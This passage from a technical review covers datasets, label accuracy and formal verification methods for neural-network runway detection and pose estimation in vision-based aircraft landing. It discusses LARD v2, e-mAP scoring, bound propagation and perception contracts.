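Five image sources can render the same file. The virtual globes Google Earth, Bing Maps and ArcGIS lay satellite photographs over a model of the terrain. The flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator build the scene from three-dimensional models and can also simulate weather and darkness. Rendering all the images took about 15 hours per source, except for Microsoft Flight Simulator, which took 40.

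Using one file for all five makes it easier to isolate the cause of a difference in results. If a detector finds a runway in the Bing image but misses it in the X-Plane image from the same pose, geometry cannot be the cause. Sharing the file also means that the set contains far fewer distinct situations than images. About 980 runways with 30 poses each give about 29,400 situations, each shown up to five times with different textures and lighting.

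Some of the planned images were unusable. The slides list how many were kept from each source. The shares below are calculated assuming exactly 980 runways.

| Image source | Images kept | Share of 29,400 planned |
|---|---|---|
| Flight Simulator | 26,959 | 92% |
| X-Plane | 25,550 | 87% |
| Google Earth | 22,762 | 77% |
| ArcGIS | 21,863 | 74% |
| Bing Maps | 18,125 | 62% |

These add up to 115,259, while the 2026 paper gives a total of around 110,000. Some poses put the camera inside a hill or below the ground. Some virtual-globe images had missing or badly degraded markings, and others showed runways whose surface rose and fell every few tens of metres because of errors in the terrain model.

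A rippling runway surface is clearly a defect of the tool, and images that show one should be removed. Degraded markings are harder to judge, because real runways also have worn or half-repainted paint. Neither the selection of airports nor the rejection of images distinguishes poor photographs from accurate photographs of worn runways, so the set probably contains too many clean, well-marked runways. Discarding poses that fall inside hills also leaves gaps, probably mostly in low approaches at airports near high ground, where pilots have less room for error.

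Finally, the team assigned about half of the airports to the training set and half to the test set. Dividing the images at random would have put the same runways in both sets, often seen from the same pose but rendered by a different source. The public release, *LARD_V2*, comes from DEEL, the French research programme behind the set, and its MIT licence allows commercial use.

### Why a few metres spoil a label

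Bougacha and colleagues took their initial corner coordinates from OurAirports, an open database of the world's airports. Its positions are usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport has repainted its markings. Each image source also fits satellite photographs to the ground slightly differently and uses its own terrain heights, so a corner that is right in Bing Maps may be wrong in X-Plane.

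With the LARD camera, whose focal length is 887 pixels, a corner that is 3 m too far to one side moves by

$$\Delta u = \frac{887 \times 3}{Z}$$

pixels at a distance of $Z$ metres. That is 0.4 pixels at 6,000 m, 2.7 at 1,000 m and 9.5 at 280 m. At about 1,300 m the error passes two pixels, the limit in Valentin and colleagues' rule of thumb. A network trained on such labels also receives contradictory examples, because the "corner" lies on the paint at one airport and on the grass at the next.

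Errors in height are just as harmful. If the stored threshold is 3 m too high, its label at 1,000 m also moves by 2.7 pixels, but upwards. On a normal descent path, moving the threshold about 44 m along the runway would have the same effect.

Errors in runway coordinates also affect bounding-box scores. If the coordinates of an entire 45 m wide runway are 5 m off to one side, a predicted box that fits the real runway exactly, seen straight on, overlaps the faulty label over 40 m of a combined 50 m. This gives an IoU of 0.8 at any distance, so the prediction counts as correct for mAP50 but as a miss at IoU thresholds of 0.85 and above.

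The pose solver also needs accurate coordinates, even if the network makes no errors. If one near corner of a 45 m wide runway is stored 3 m too far out, the solver uses a width of 48 m. A solver that estimates distance from width then overestimates the distance by 6.7%, or 400 m at 6,000 m. A 1 m error in the width would be enough to account for the 2.2% median error that Theau and Ducoffe found with true corners.

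### Calibrating the corners

The virtual globes cannot supply better coordinates, since a runway there is just part of a photograph. The simulators have internal databases, but these are inaccessible, poorly documented or not accurate enough. Bougacha and colleagues therefore measured the corners separately in each source, in four steps:

1. They placed a virtual camera at a fixed height above the centre of each threshold, looking straight down and aligned with the runway, and captured an image.
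2. They discarded images without a visible runway or clear threshold stripes. According to the slides, they labelled about 3,400 images by hand and used them to train a network that sorted a collection of 12,000, of which they kept 8,000.
3. They marked the threshold stripes by hand in 500 images and trained a detector from YOLO, a widely used family of fast object detectors, to draw a box around the stripes in the rest. Since the runway points straight up in these images, the bottom corners of the box mark the two ends of the threshold.
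4. They knew the camera's position and field of view, so they could project those two pixels back onto the ground and read off a latitude and longitude.

Images taken from straight above avoid most of the difficulty of landing-camera images because the runway is large, it always has the same orientation, and each pixel covers the same distance throughout the image. Once an image source has its own database of runway corners, a script can label all of its images in a few minutes.

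Bougacha and colleagues do not report how much error remains in the corner positions, which an assurance case would need. The camera's height above the ground comes from a terrain model, so an error in that model changes the scale of the measurement. The third step also measures the stripes, which often stop up to 3 m short of the runway's edge. This is not a problem as long as the solver uses the same points, but an aircraft's navigation database may store the corners of the pavement instead. A network trained on the ends of the stripes would then locate different points from those in the database.

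### Runways near the edge of the domain

An image of a single-runway airport needs one label, but an image of a large airport may show four or five runways, so the team had to decide which ones a detector should report. They checked each runway against the approach cone and labelled it In ODD if all six pose parameters, measured relative to that runway, lay inside the cone.

A sharp boundary caused problems, partly because runways are in slightly different places in each source, so a pose just inside the cone in Google Earth can be just outside it in Bing Maps. Rotations affect one another too. If an aircraft banks by 30 degrees and then pitches by 10 degrees about its own wings, its nose also swings about 5 degrees sideways. A bank and a pitch that are each within their limits can therefore combine to produce a yaw outside its limit.

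Bougacha and colleagues added small tolerances and a second category, Extended ODD, for runways where at least one parameter exceeds its range but none exceeds twice the limit. For the lateral angle, this means between 3 and 6 degrees. "Twice the limit" is ambiguous for an uneven range such as 1.8 to 5.2 degrees of descent, and their paper does not define it further.

When an aircraft is lined up with one of two parallel runways 230 m apart, with thresholds side by side, the other runway is In ODD until the aircraft is about 4.4 km away, and Extended ODD from there to about 2.2 km. Closer than that, the other runway belongs to neither category, although it is still in view and about 20 pixels wide, so even a perfect box around it counts as a false alarm. Similar false alarms occurred in a project that trained a runway detector on two other synthetic sets. According to the project's page,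 Carnegie Mellon University's *Methods and Results*, most false alarms were either very distant runways or second runways at the same airport.

Ordinary mAP forces a choice about the Extended ODD runways. If the evaluator leaves them out of the list of correct answers, a detector loses marks for finding them. If the evaluator includes them, it loses marks for missing them. Bougacha and colleagues wanted to do neither, so they introduced an extended score, e-mAP:

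$$\text{e-mAP}_\tau = \max_{J \subseteq E} \; \text{mAP}_\tau\big(\{B_i\}_{i \in I \cup J},\, \{\hat{B}_p\}\big)$$

Here $I$ is the set of In ODD runways, $E$ the set of Extended ODD runways, $B_i$ the true box of runway $i$, $\hat{B}_p$ the predicted boxes, and $\tau$ the IoU threshold. The formula computes the score for every possible selection $J$ of Extended ODD runways, counting those runways as correct answers too, and takes the highest.

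Suppose an image shows one In ODD runway and one Extended ODD runway, and a detector finds both but is more confident about the second. Ordinary mAP on In ODD runways treats the second detection as a false alarm ranked above the only correct box, so the average precision is 0.5. With e-mAP, adding the second runway to $J$ raises the average precision to 1. A detector that finds only the In ODD runway also scores 1, with $J$ left empty.

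This makes e-mAP lenient by design. A detector that randomly reports some near-boundary runways and not others scores as well as one that follows a consistent rule. e-mAP is useful for comparing detectors that treat the boundary differently, but it cannot show whether a detector respects the boundary.

### Two detectors, two training rules

The team trained two YOLOv8 detectors with the same settings to find out whether near-boundary runways belong in the training data. The first had only In ODD runways as targets, so its training treated Extended ODD runways as background. The second had both kinds as targets. The test images contained 53,610 In ODD and 8,178 Extended ODD runways.

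| Runways counted as correct | Score | Trained on In ODD only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ODD | mAP50 | 0.967 | 0.870 |
| In ODD and all Extended ODD | mAP50 | 0.908 | 0.967 |
| In ODD and the best selection of Extended ODD | e-mAP50 | 0.965 | 0.969 |
| In ODD | mAP50:95 | 0.697 | 0.627 |
| In ODD and the best selection of Extended ODD | e-mAP50:95 | 0.688 | 0.698 |

The second detector found 7,808 of the Extended ODD runways (95.5%), compared with 4,632 (56.6%) for the first. Bougacha and colleagues conclude that the added examples slightly reduce precision inside the cone and greatly improve detection around its edge.

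The second detector's loss inside the cone may be smaller than the drop from 0.967 to 0.870, because the In ODD test penalised it for every Extended ODD runway it correctly found. The gap disappears under e-mAP, which does not penalise those detections. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that training on both In ODD and Extended ODD runways made the detector worse at finding the runways it was meant to find.

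Bougacha and colleagues treat the 56.6% as good generalisation, because the first detector found runways that it had never had as targets. But the detector was meant to report only runways inside the cone, and by that standard it failed on more than half of the near-boundary cases. It probably could not have done better. A runway seen from 3.1 degrees off the centreline looks almost the same as one seen from 2.9 degrees, so a single image may not contain enough information to tell whether the runway is inside the cone. A landing system that must ignore runways outside its domain will likely need to compute a pose first and then exclude them.

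Both detectors also drew many extra boxes. For 61,788 labelled runways, the first drew 80,002 boxes and the second drew 100,504, so at least 18,000 and 38,000 boxes respectively matched no labelled runway. Most of these must have had low confidence, since average precision is still high. A landing system would use a threshold to discard them, but the published scores do not show how many correct runway detections the threshold would also discard.

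The averages also hide any effect of distance. An mAP50 of 0.967 combines results for runways 7 pixels wide with results for runways more than 100 pixels wide. The team lists a separate evaluation for each of the three segments as future work.

### Labels drawn by hand and sets for segmentation

*BARS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a set of 10,256 X-Plane images from about 40 airports in some 15 countries. The set is for segmentation, in which a network marks the exact pixels of an object instead of drawing a box around it. The labels cover the runway, the threshold stripes and the two aiming-point marks. The images vary in weather and light, and cover the descent from a height of 500 m to the runway.

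They drew outlines by hand and used geometry to reduce the work. For each runway, they outlined all three kinds of object in one image, then flattened the view so that the runway became a rectangle seen from above. This gave the relative size and position of the markings. In every other image of that runway, they outlined only the runway itself and computed the other outlines.

With this method, a person marks what is visible, so errors in an airport database cannot affect the labels, but the labels are limited to what that person can see. Chen and colleagues removed images in which the runway was too far away to outline, although a landing system most needs testing on such images. They also do not describe any record of the aircraft's pose, which is needed to check the images against an approach cone or measure the error of a computed position.

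*VALNet* (2024) introduced another public segmentation set, the Runway Landing Dataset, along with a network designed to handle large changes in the runway's size and angle. Bougacha and colleagues report that the set's images come mainly from X-Plane and cover complete landing sequences in varied weather. Both this set and BARS therefore include conditions that LARD v2 leaves out, but each depends mostly or entirely on one simulator.

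### Starting from recorded flights

*Curating Datasets for Visual Runway Detection* (Lindén, Tagebrand and colleagues, 2021) takes its poses from real traffic, whereas LARD's come from ranges that engineers chose. The team, from the aircraft maker Saab and Mälardalen University in Sweden, used ADS-B, the system through which airliners regularly broadcast their position. They collected broadcasts within 9 nautical miles of a runway in Lisbon and kept only those from aircraft descending towards it.

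They then compared three ways of turning these recordings into poses for X-Plane:

- The first fitted smooth curves to the average and the spread of the aircraft's positions as they changed with distance, and drew new positions from a normal distribution.
- The second did the same separately for each nautical mile.
- The third picked recorded positions and moved each one at random within a box measuring 40 m in every direction.

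They rendered 8,000 images with each of the three methods, and another 8,000 from the unaltered recordings. Detectors trained on the four sets performed about equally well, with slightly better results where positions were more varied. The second method did best on distant runways and the third on near ones, and each had the widest spread of positions at the distance where it did best. The third also kept some of the late turns that real aircraft make, while the normal distributions smoothed most of them away.

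Changing the airport affected accuracy far more than changing the time of day, cloud or attitude. When Lindén and colleagues tested detectors trained only on Lisbon, accuracy dropped sharply at Paris-Orly and fell to a fraction of the original at Hamad International in Qatar. Some drop is expected when a detector has been trained on only one runway, but its size supports the use of 260 airports in LARD v2, with separate airports for training and testing.

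Recorded flights also have limitations. Lindén and colleagues used only Airbus A320 flights and set the attitude separately from the recorded positions. They also ran into the coordinate problem. On average, the aircraft converged on a line about 8 m to one side of the stored runway centreline, which the team concluded was probably wrong. LARD v2's calibration might have corrected it.

The two approaches are easy to combine. LARD v2's generator can draw poses from normal distributions and accepts external lists of poses, including ADS-B tracks. It could therefore produce one image set that covers the cone evenly and another that reflects how aircraft fly.

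### What LARD v2 leaves out

So far only the evenly spread set exists, and it contains many unusual approaches. Only about 41% of its vertical angles fall within the range of an ILS glideslope set at three degrees. Beyond 4,500 m, the aircraft is banked more than ten degrees in two thirds of the poses. These unusual approaches help with training and with finding out how a network fails. But a detector's success rate on these images does not estimate its success rate in service, which depends on how often each condition occurs.

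Bougacha and colleagues also limited the set to good weather, because some of the virtual globes cannot render anything else and the team wanted all five sources to show the same conditions. They plan separate sets for night, weather and the seasons.

Airbus already has real images of some of these conditions. Fritsch and colleagues trained on 6,730 images from 230 approaches at 95 airports, taken by day and night in various weather and continuing to 1 km past the threshold. Their training and test images come from different airports, as in LARD v2. Klushyn and colleagues had over a million real images, taken by day, at night, at dawn and at dusk. Both sets belong to Airbus, so outside researchers cannot use them to check the synthetic images.

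LARD v2's labels also do not fully distinguish between parallel runways. Airports identify these by the letters L, C and R, for left, centre and right. The scenario file records the letter of the runway the aircraft is approaching, but the detector learns only a single class, "runway", so its output does not show which runway's coordinates the pose solver should use. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) list mislabelled corners among the subtle faults that can produce a wrong pose in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*.

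Often the image does not show which runway is which either. The painted letters are shorter than the threshold stripes, so the camera cannot resolve them over most of the approach. The order of the runways identifies them if both runways of a pair are visible, but if only one is visible, or two out of three, the same image can fit more than one set of letters. Anyone who trains a corner network on these images has to choose a rule for such cases, and to apply that rule the system on board needs information from outside the image, such as a rough position or the runway the crew has selected.

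## The case for mathematical proof

An image set such as LARD v2 is only a sample, however carefully engineers choose its poses. Between any two poses lie infinitely many others, and from each the camera could record many slightly different images, depending on the light and sensor noise. Researchers in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, want statements that cover all of these images. Unlike a test on individual images, a proof can show that a network finds the runway corners in every image of a set, including images that nobody has rendered.

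The set of images that differ only slightly from a given image is far too large to test one by one. If each pixel in a greyscale image of 112 by 112 pixels can stay as it is or become one grey level darker or lighter, the number of possible images has nearly 6,000 digits. They all look the same to a person, but networks sometimes give different answers for images that look identical.

A verifier is a program that takes a network $f$, a set of inputs $X$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$, and tries to decide whether

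$$\forall x \in X: \; f(x) \in Y$$

If the statement is false, the verifier may find a counterexample, an input in $X$ for which the network gives an unacceptable output. Developers can use either result, since a counterexample is a specific failure to fix before flight. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) report in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* that EASA expects such proofs to become one way of complying with its requirements, although it considers today's tools limited in the network sizes and kinds of property they can handle.

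### How a verifier computes bounds

Many verifiers use bound propagation, which computes limits on a network's output that are guaranteed to hold for every input in a given set. The simplest form replaces each pixel's value with an interval and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer.

Suppose a network has two input pixels, with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A neuron computes a linear function of the pixels and then applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative values with zero:

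$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.6, \qquad y = \max(0, z)$$

The value of $z$ is lowest when $x_1$ is as small and $x_2$ as large as possible, and highest in the opposite case:

$$z_{\min} = 2(0.5) - 0.6 - 0.6 = -0.2, \qquad z_{\max} = 2(0.7) - 0.4 - 0.6 = 0.4$$

After the ReLU, $y$ lies between 0 and 0.4. These limits hold for infinitely many inputs, and they are exact.

They become loose when a later layer combines several neurons. For example, a second neuron could compute $y' = \max(0, z')$ with $z' = 2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, so that $z'$ is always 0.1 more than $z$. Its output lies between 0 and 0.5. If the next layer computes $y' - y$, the true result always lies between 0 and 0.1. But the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same pixels, so the calculation allows for $y' = 0$ together with $y = 0.4$, which can never happen. It gives a range from −0.4 to 0.5, nine times as wide as the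 true range. The following layer starts from this inflated range and adds its own error. After dozens of layers, the limits may be too wide to prove anything, even about a network that behaves perfectly.

Symbolic bound propagation reduces this problem by carrying formulas in the original pixels through the network, which preserves the fact that $z' - z$ is always 0.1. Some looseness remains because the ReLU bends at zero, so no linear formula can match it exactly. The method instead bounds it between two straight lines, here $z \le y \le \tfrac{2}{3}(z + 0.2)$, with a similar pair for $y'$. This narrows $y' - y$ to between −0.1 and 0.2.

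Even this range is too wide to prove that $y'$ never falls below $y$, but the verifier can then split the problem into two cases. When $z$ is at least zero, both neurons are in their linear part and $y'$ exceeds $y$ by exactly 0.1. When $z$ is negative, $y$ is zero and $y'$ cannot be less than zero. The property holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

Each additional neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases, so thirty such neurons can produce more than a billion. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021) point out in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case. A complete verifier keeps splitting cases until it finds a proof or a counterexample, however long that takes, while an incomplete one uses loose bounds and sometimes returns no answer.

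### Which images can occur

The set $X$ is easy to write down for some aviation networks. One Boeing network in the same 2021 study predicts collisions at airports without a control tower from eight numbers: the position, heading and speed of two vehicles. The team's verifier, Venus, resolved every query about it in less than a second. The study also covered a Boeing image classifier with about 100,000 neurons, which takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. Proving that its classification stayed the same when every pixel could change by 0.0001 took about 2,500 seconds per image. When the changes could be ten times larger, Venus reached its two-hour limit on 12 of 20 images.

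Proof is difficult partly because images have so many pixels, and also because an engineer cannot easily specify which combinations of pixel values are possible, as they could for speeds. Six ranges define the approach cone exactly, but no formula lists the images a camera could record inside it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) observe in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* that someone would have to define every image in pixel space that looks like a runway. Proofs about vision therefore need a mathematical description of which images can occur, and researchers have tried several.

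### Small changes to known images

The simplest approach starts from an existing image and allows limited changes to it. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues (2023) did this for a prototype landing network from Boeing in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation*. The network locates 16 keypoints: the four runway corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. For each keypoint it outputs a heatmap, an image whose brightest pixel marks the estimated position. The team required all 16 estimated positions to stay the same when the input image changes within set limits. They picked 20 images at random and allowed the verifier three hours.

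| Change to the image | Largest change | Proved | Counterexample found | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the whole image | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast of the whole image | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise, each pixel separately | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as usual, one grey level of an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004. The brightness proofs for 16 images then cover shifts of about 13 grey levels in either direction, which is a useful guarantee. The noise proofs cover only tiny changes. Boeing's software shrinks each camera image from 4,000 by 3,096 pixels to 112 by 112, so each remaining pixel represents about a thousand camera pixels. If the software averages them, changing one camera pixel by one grey level shifts the result by about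 0.000004, which is 400 times the limit in the noise proofs. For noise of a quarter of a grey level, the verifier proved nothing and found eight counterexamples. Kouvaros and colleagues note that counterexamples often look the same as the original image.

Noise is harder to deal with than a change in brightness because it can alter 12,544 pixels independently, whereas a single number describes a brightness change. Confining the noise to small squares around the keypoints improved the results. At a limit of 0.01, all the images passed with squares of size 2, and none passed with squares of size 64.

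The property has two weaknesses. It compares each keypoint with the network's prediction for the unchanged image, so a keypoint in the wrong place passes as long as it stays there. It is also stricter than a landing system needs. At long range, shifting all four corners sideways together by one pixel does little harm, while moving the left and right corners apart by one pixel changes the estimated distance by hundreds of metres. A requirement on all the keypoints together can distinguish these cases, and *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) develops a way to verify such requirements.

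Elboher and colleagues, from the Hebrew University and Airbus, studied a classifier for use during taxiing, which decides whether an image shows an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. For the 1,145 of 1,342 test images that it classified correctly, they examined how much each image could change before the classification changed. To represent brightness, they added one input neuron that feeds equally into every pixel, so the verifier has only one unknown. They got about 60% of their answers without running the verifier, because a network that tolerates a large change also tolerates a smaller one of the same kind, and a counterexample for a small change also counts against a larger one.

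The verifier finished its analysis of noise and brightness within the time limit for 1,097 images. It proved that 958 of them (87%) keep their classification under any brightness shift of up to 0.5, half the full scale. It could prove the same for only 235 (21%) under noise of up to 0.05. For contrast changes of up to 50%, it succeeded on 839 of the 1,145 images (73%). Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring because outdoor light is unpredictable, while engineers can partly reduce sensor noise.

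This comparison is less informative than it appears, because a network that tolerates noise of a given size must also tolerate a brightness change of that size. A uniform shift of 0.05, for example, is one of the patterns that noise of up to 0.05 allows. The verifier also searches for the worst possible pattern, which a sensor would almost never produce by chance. A counterexample therefore shows that the network is sensitive, but not how often it would fail.

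The proofs in both studies cover only chosen images and variations of them within set noise limits. If the aircraft moves ten metres to one side, the pixels along both runway edges can change by much more than those limits, and the proof no longer applies. Proofs for twenty images therefore represent only twenty positions. Among other verifiers, VerifIoU bounds the overlap between boxes, and Theau and Ducoffe's varies the camera's pose around a given image.

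### A camera model joined to the network

Perspective geometry determines where the runway's edges appear in the image from any given position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses this to express the camera as a neural network, with weights calculated from the camera's properties instead of learned. Feeding this network's output into the network that steers the aircraft creates a single network that maps the aircraft's position to a control command. The verifier can then work with a range of positions, which engineers know how to specify.

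The main obstacle is that perspective involves dividing by distance, while a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoided the division by describing the aircraft's position through the image coordinates of the ends of the runway's edges. Whether an edge crosses a given pixel then depends on the signs of a few linear expressions, which ReLUs can compute.

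The camera model needs 68 neurons per pixel for each edge. For two edges in a 16-by-16-pixel image, it needs about 35,000 neurons, compared with 256 in the controller the team wanted to verify. At LARD's resolution, the camera model alone would need over 140 million neurons.

The possible positions were divided into 4,096 regions. A model of the aircraft's motion over two seconds of flight, in 20 steps of a tenth of a second, showed how far the command could vary within a region without leading the aircraft into a specified unsafe state. The verifier then checked that the controller's commands stayed within that limit. This took 76 seconds per region on average, and at that rate all the regions would take about three and a half days.

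The simulated landing was very simple. The image contained only the runway's edges, drawn as white lines on black. The aircraft flew at a constant 25 m/s, always pointed along the runway, and the controller changed only its pitch. With LARD's field of view, a runway 45 m wide and one kilometre away would span about 0.6 of a pixel in an image 16 pixels wide. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the method cannot yet represent image noise and that the computation it requires depends directly on the number of pixels.

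### An estimator with a guaranteed error

A year later, the same two researchers turned the problem around. Instead of verifying an existing network, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, designed a position estimator so that its error has a proven limit. It works as follows:

1. Before the flight, engineers divide the possible positions into small regions. For each region, the camera model gives every pixel that a runway edge could occupy, and these pixels form a mask.
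2. In flight, the system applies each mask to the camera image and deletes everything outside it.
3. It checks whether the remaining pixels form a line at an angle and offset that are possible for that region. The region that matches best contains the aircraft.
4. An ordinary, unverified network also estimates the position. If its estimate lies in the matching region, the system accepts it. Otherwise the system uses the centre of the region.

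The error then satisfies

$$\lVert \xi - \hat{\xi} \rVert \le 4 L_h \delta$$

where $\xi$ is the aircraft's true state, $\hat{\xi}$ the estimate, and $\delta$ the radius of a region, measured in image coordinates. The constant $L_h$ is the most that the state can change per unit of change in those coordinates. It is large at long range, so the guarantee is weak there unless the regions are very small.

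The proof assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no stray pixels fall inside the mask for the correct region. A visible parallel runway violates the first assumption, and taxiways that meet the runway's edge would probably violate the second.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry tested the design indoors with a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. They used a 640-by-480-pixel event camera, which records only pixels whose brightness changes. Preparing each of the 27 regions took about 20 minutes, or nine hours altogether. The camera recorded 1,320 images. They describe two of these in detail, and the error was within the guaranteed limit for both.

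The 2023 design included only one angle, and its tests held the sideways position fixed. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extended the approach to all six pose parameters and to any flat object of known shape, such as a traffic sign or a runway marking. Its detector uses the fact that two black-and-white images must be identical if they differ by less than one pixel. If a grid of poses is so fine that moving to the nearest grid point changes the image by less than one pixel, a finite number of rendered images covers every pose in between.

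The guarantee also allows a fixed number of wrong pixels, scattered or clustered, each of which adds a set amount to the error bound. A large obstruction or an overall change in light can exceed this number, and the guarantee then no longer holds. The whole object must also be visible, and any two poses that produce the same image must be close together. Both conditions are hard to meet during landing. The near end of the runway leaves the image late in the approach, and at long range, positions hundreds of metres apart could probably produce the same black-and-white image.

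### A learned image generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues argue that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric link between position and image, so they trained a network to produce the images. Their example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. A separate small network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off, and a simple rule converts these estimates into a steering angle.

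The team collected 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator and used them to train a generative adversarial network. This is a pair of networks in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Joining the generator to the controller creates a single network with four inputs instead of one per pixel.

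Katz and colleagues then divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree. For each cell, the verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle $\phi$ that the controller could command. The equations of motion give the next position $p$ and heading error $\theta$:

$$p \leftarrow p + v\,\Delta t \sin\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{v}{L}\,\Delta t \tan\phi$$

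Here $v$ is the speed, $L$ the distance between the front and back wheels, and $\Delta t$ the time step. Applying the equations to a whole cell gives every cell the aircraft could reach next. The team worked backwards from the cells beyond the runway's edge and marked each cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway. All the others are proven safe, including every starting position on the runway with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is less than ten degrees, the aircraft reaches a small area near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

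This result covers a whole journey, including errors that build up from one image to the next, whereas the proofs about pixel changes cover one image at a time. But it required heavy simplification. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the researchers reduced the original images from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in grey, and replaced their first generator with a simpler network that the verifier could handle.

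One of the two versions of the simpler generator shows the risk in this approach. It only produced images taken between the dashes of the centreline, so a proof based on it could have been mathematically correct and still left out every image with a dash in view. Katz and colleagues noticed the fault and used the other version.

Newer work, such as *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), replaces the generator with a world model, a network that predicts how the scene develops. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) evaluates such models on the same taxiing problem and on emergency braking by a car. It applies its verification procedure only to braking, which it describes as the benchmark that remains open.

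### Assuming a limit on the error

A proof can also leave out the images. The analyst assumes that the network's error never exceeds some limit and proves that the aircraft will then land safely. Researchers call this kind of limit a perception contract.

A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose the aircraft is $y_t$ metres to one side of the centreline, the camera system reports $y_t + e_t$, and the autopilot removes a fraction $k$ of the reported offset at each step. If the error $e_t$ is never larger than $E$, then

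$$y_{t+1} = y_t - k(y_t + e_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad |y_t| \le (1-k)^t\,|y_0| + E$$

With $k = 0.1$ and errors of up to 3 m, an aircraft that starts 40 m to one side is within 4.7 m of the centreline after 30 steps, whatever pattern the errors follow. This bound does not depend on the size of the network or the number of pixels.

A group at the University of Illinois has applied this approach to landing. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) cites the group's 2023 case studies of perception contracts for automatic landing. In *A Framework for Testing and Verification of Vision-Based Automated Landing* (2023), Jia, a member of the group, built a simulation in which a neural network estimates the aircraft's pose and the aircraft steers by that estimate. Running the complete system helps identify the conditions under which it lands safely.

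Santa Cruz and colleagues object that methods of this type assume a limit on the error instead of deriving it. In the example, someone still has to show that the error stays below 3 m, and without a model of the images, that requires testing. The method is still valuable for setting requirements. A proof about the whole landing could, for example, supply the margin of *x* pixels that Cappi and colleagues left unspecified for the detector's box.

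### Who validates the image model?

Most of the networks and images in these proofs are much smaller than those of a practical landing system. LARD v2 images are 1,024 pixels on each side.

| Work | Network | Image | Property | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kouvaros and colleagues, keypoints | 75 layers, about 2 million weights | 112 × 112, grey | No keypoint moves | Up to 3 hours allowed |
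| Elboher and colleagues | About 8,000 neurons | 32 × 32, grey | Classification stays the same | Averages from 20 seconds to 40 minutes per question |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry, camera model | 256 neurons, plus about 35,000 for the camera | 16 × 16, black and white | Aircraft avoids an unsafe state | 76 seconds per region |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry, estimator | Masks and line filters derived from the camera model | 640 × 480, black and white | Position error stays below a limit | 20 minutes per region |
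| Katz and colleagues | Generator with 4 layers of 256 neurons, plus a small controller | 8 × 16, grey | Aircraft stays on the runway | 16,384 cells |

Faster computers and better algorithms will probably narrow this gap, but they will not establish whether the images in the proof match those the camera will record. A proof rules out failures only for images inside the modelled set. If engineers can show only that 99.9% of real images belong to that set, the proof cannot support a claimed failure rate below one in a thousand images.

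Santa Cruz and Shoukry criticize learned image models, including the generator that Katz and colleagues trained, because researchers have only tested them on samples. The uncertainty that the proof was meant to remove therefore remains in the model. But their own geometric model has a similar weakness. It places the runway's edges correctly but omits shadows, glare, rain and worn paint. Its assumptions about stray pixels have to cover all of these, and whether they do also has to be checked against real images.

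Katz and colleagues measure their generator's recall, which is the share of training images that lie within a chosen distance of the closest image it can produce. Recall clearly distinguished the faulty generator from the better one. However, all the training images show the same 200 m of one runway in one simulator, so recall doesn't measure how well the generator covers other runways or weather. The proof also covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues consider it unlikely that the generator reproduces any training image exactly, so, strictly, the proof may not apply even to the training images. To include them, it would have to allow for noise around every generated image. They leave this to future work, and the proofs for Boeing's keypoint network failed when they had to account for noise.

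The 2026 estimator's allowance for wrong pixels provides such a margin, but only for black-and-white images. A conversion step must first turn the camera's picture into a clean black-and-white outline, and the guarantee depends on that step making few enough mistakes. On a real approach, another neural network might well do the conversion.

A better defence is that engineers can validate an image model separately from the network. They could compare the model with real approaches once and then use it for every retrained version of the network, instead of repeating ordinary tests each time. A written model also makes omissions easier to find. The absence of rain is obvious in a model with two white lines but can go unnoticed in a test set. This is a good reason to write the model down, but engineers would still need just as many real images to check it. So far, researchers have mainly compared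 their models with simulator images, a tabletop runway and traffic signs.

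## The case for checking each estimate in flight

A landing system has to interpret only the images its camera records, one at a time, rather than every possible image. Supporters of in-flight checking accept that the network will sometimes be wrong, and they try to show that the rest of the system catches each error before the autopilot acts on it.

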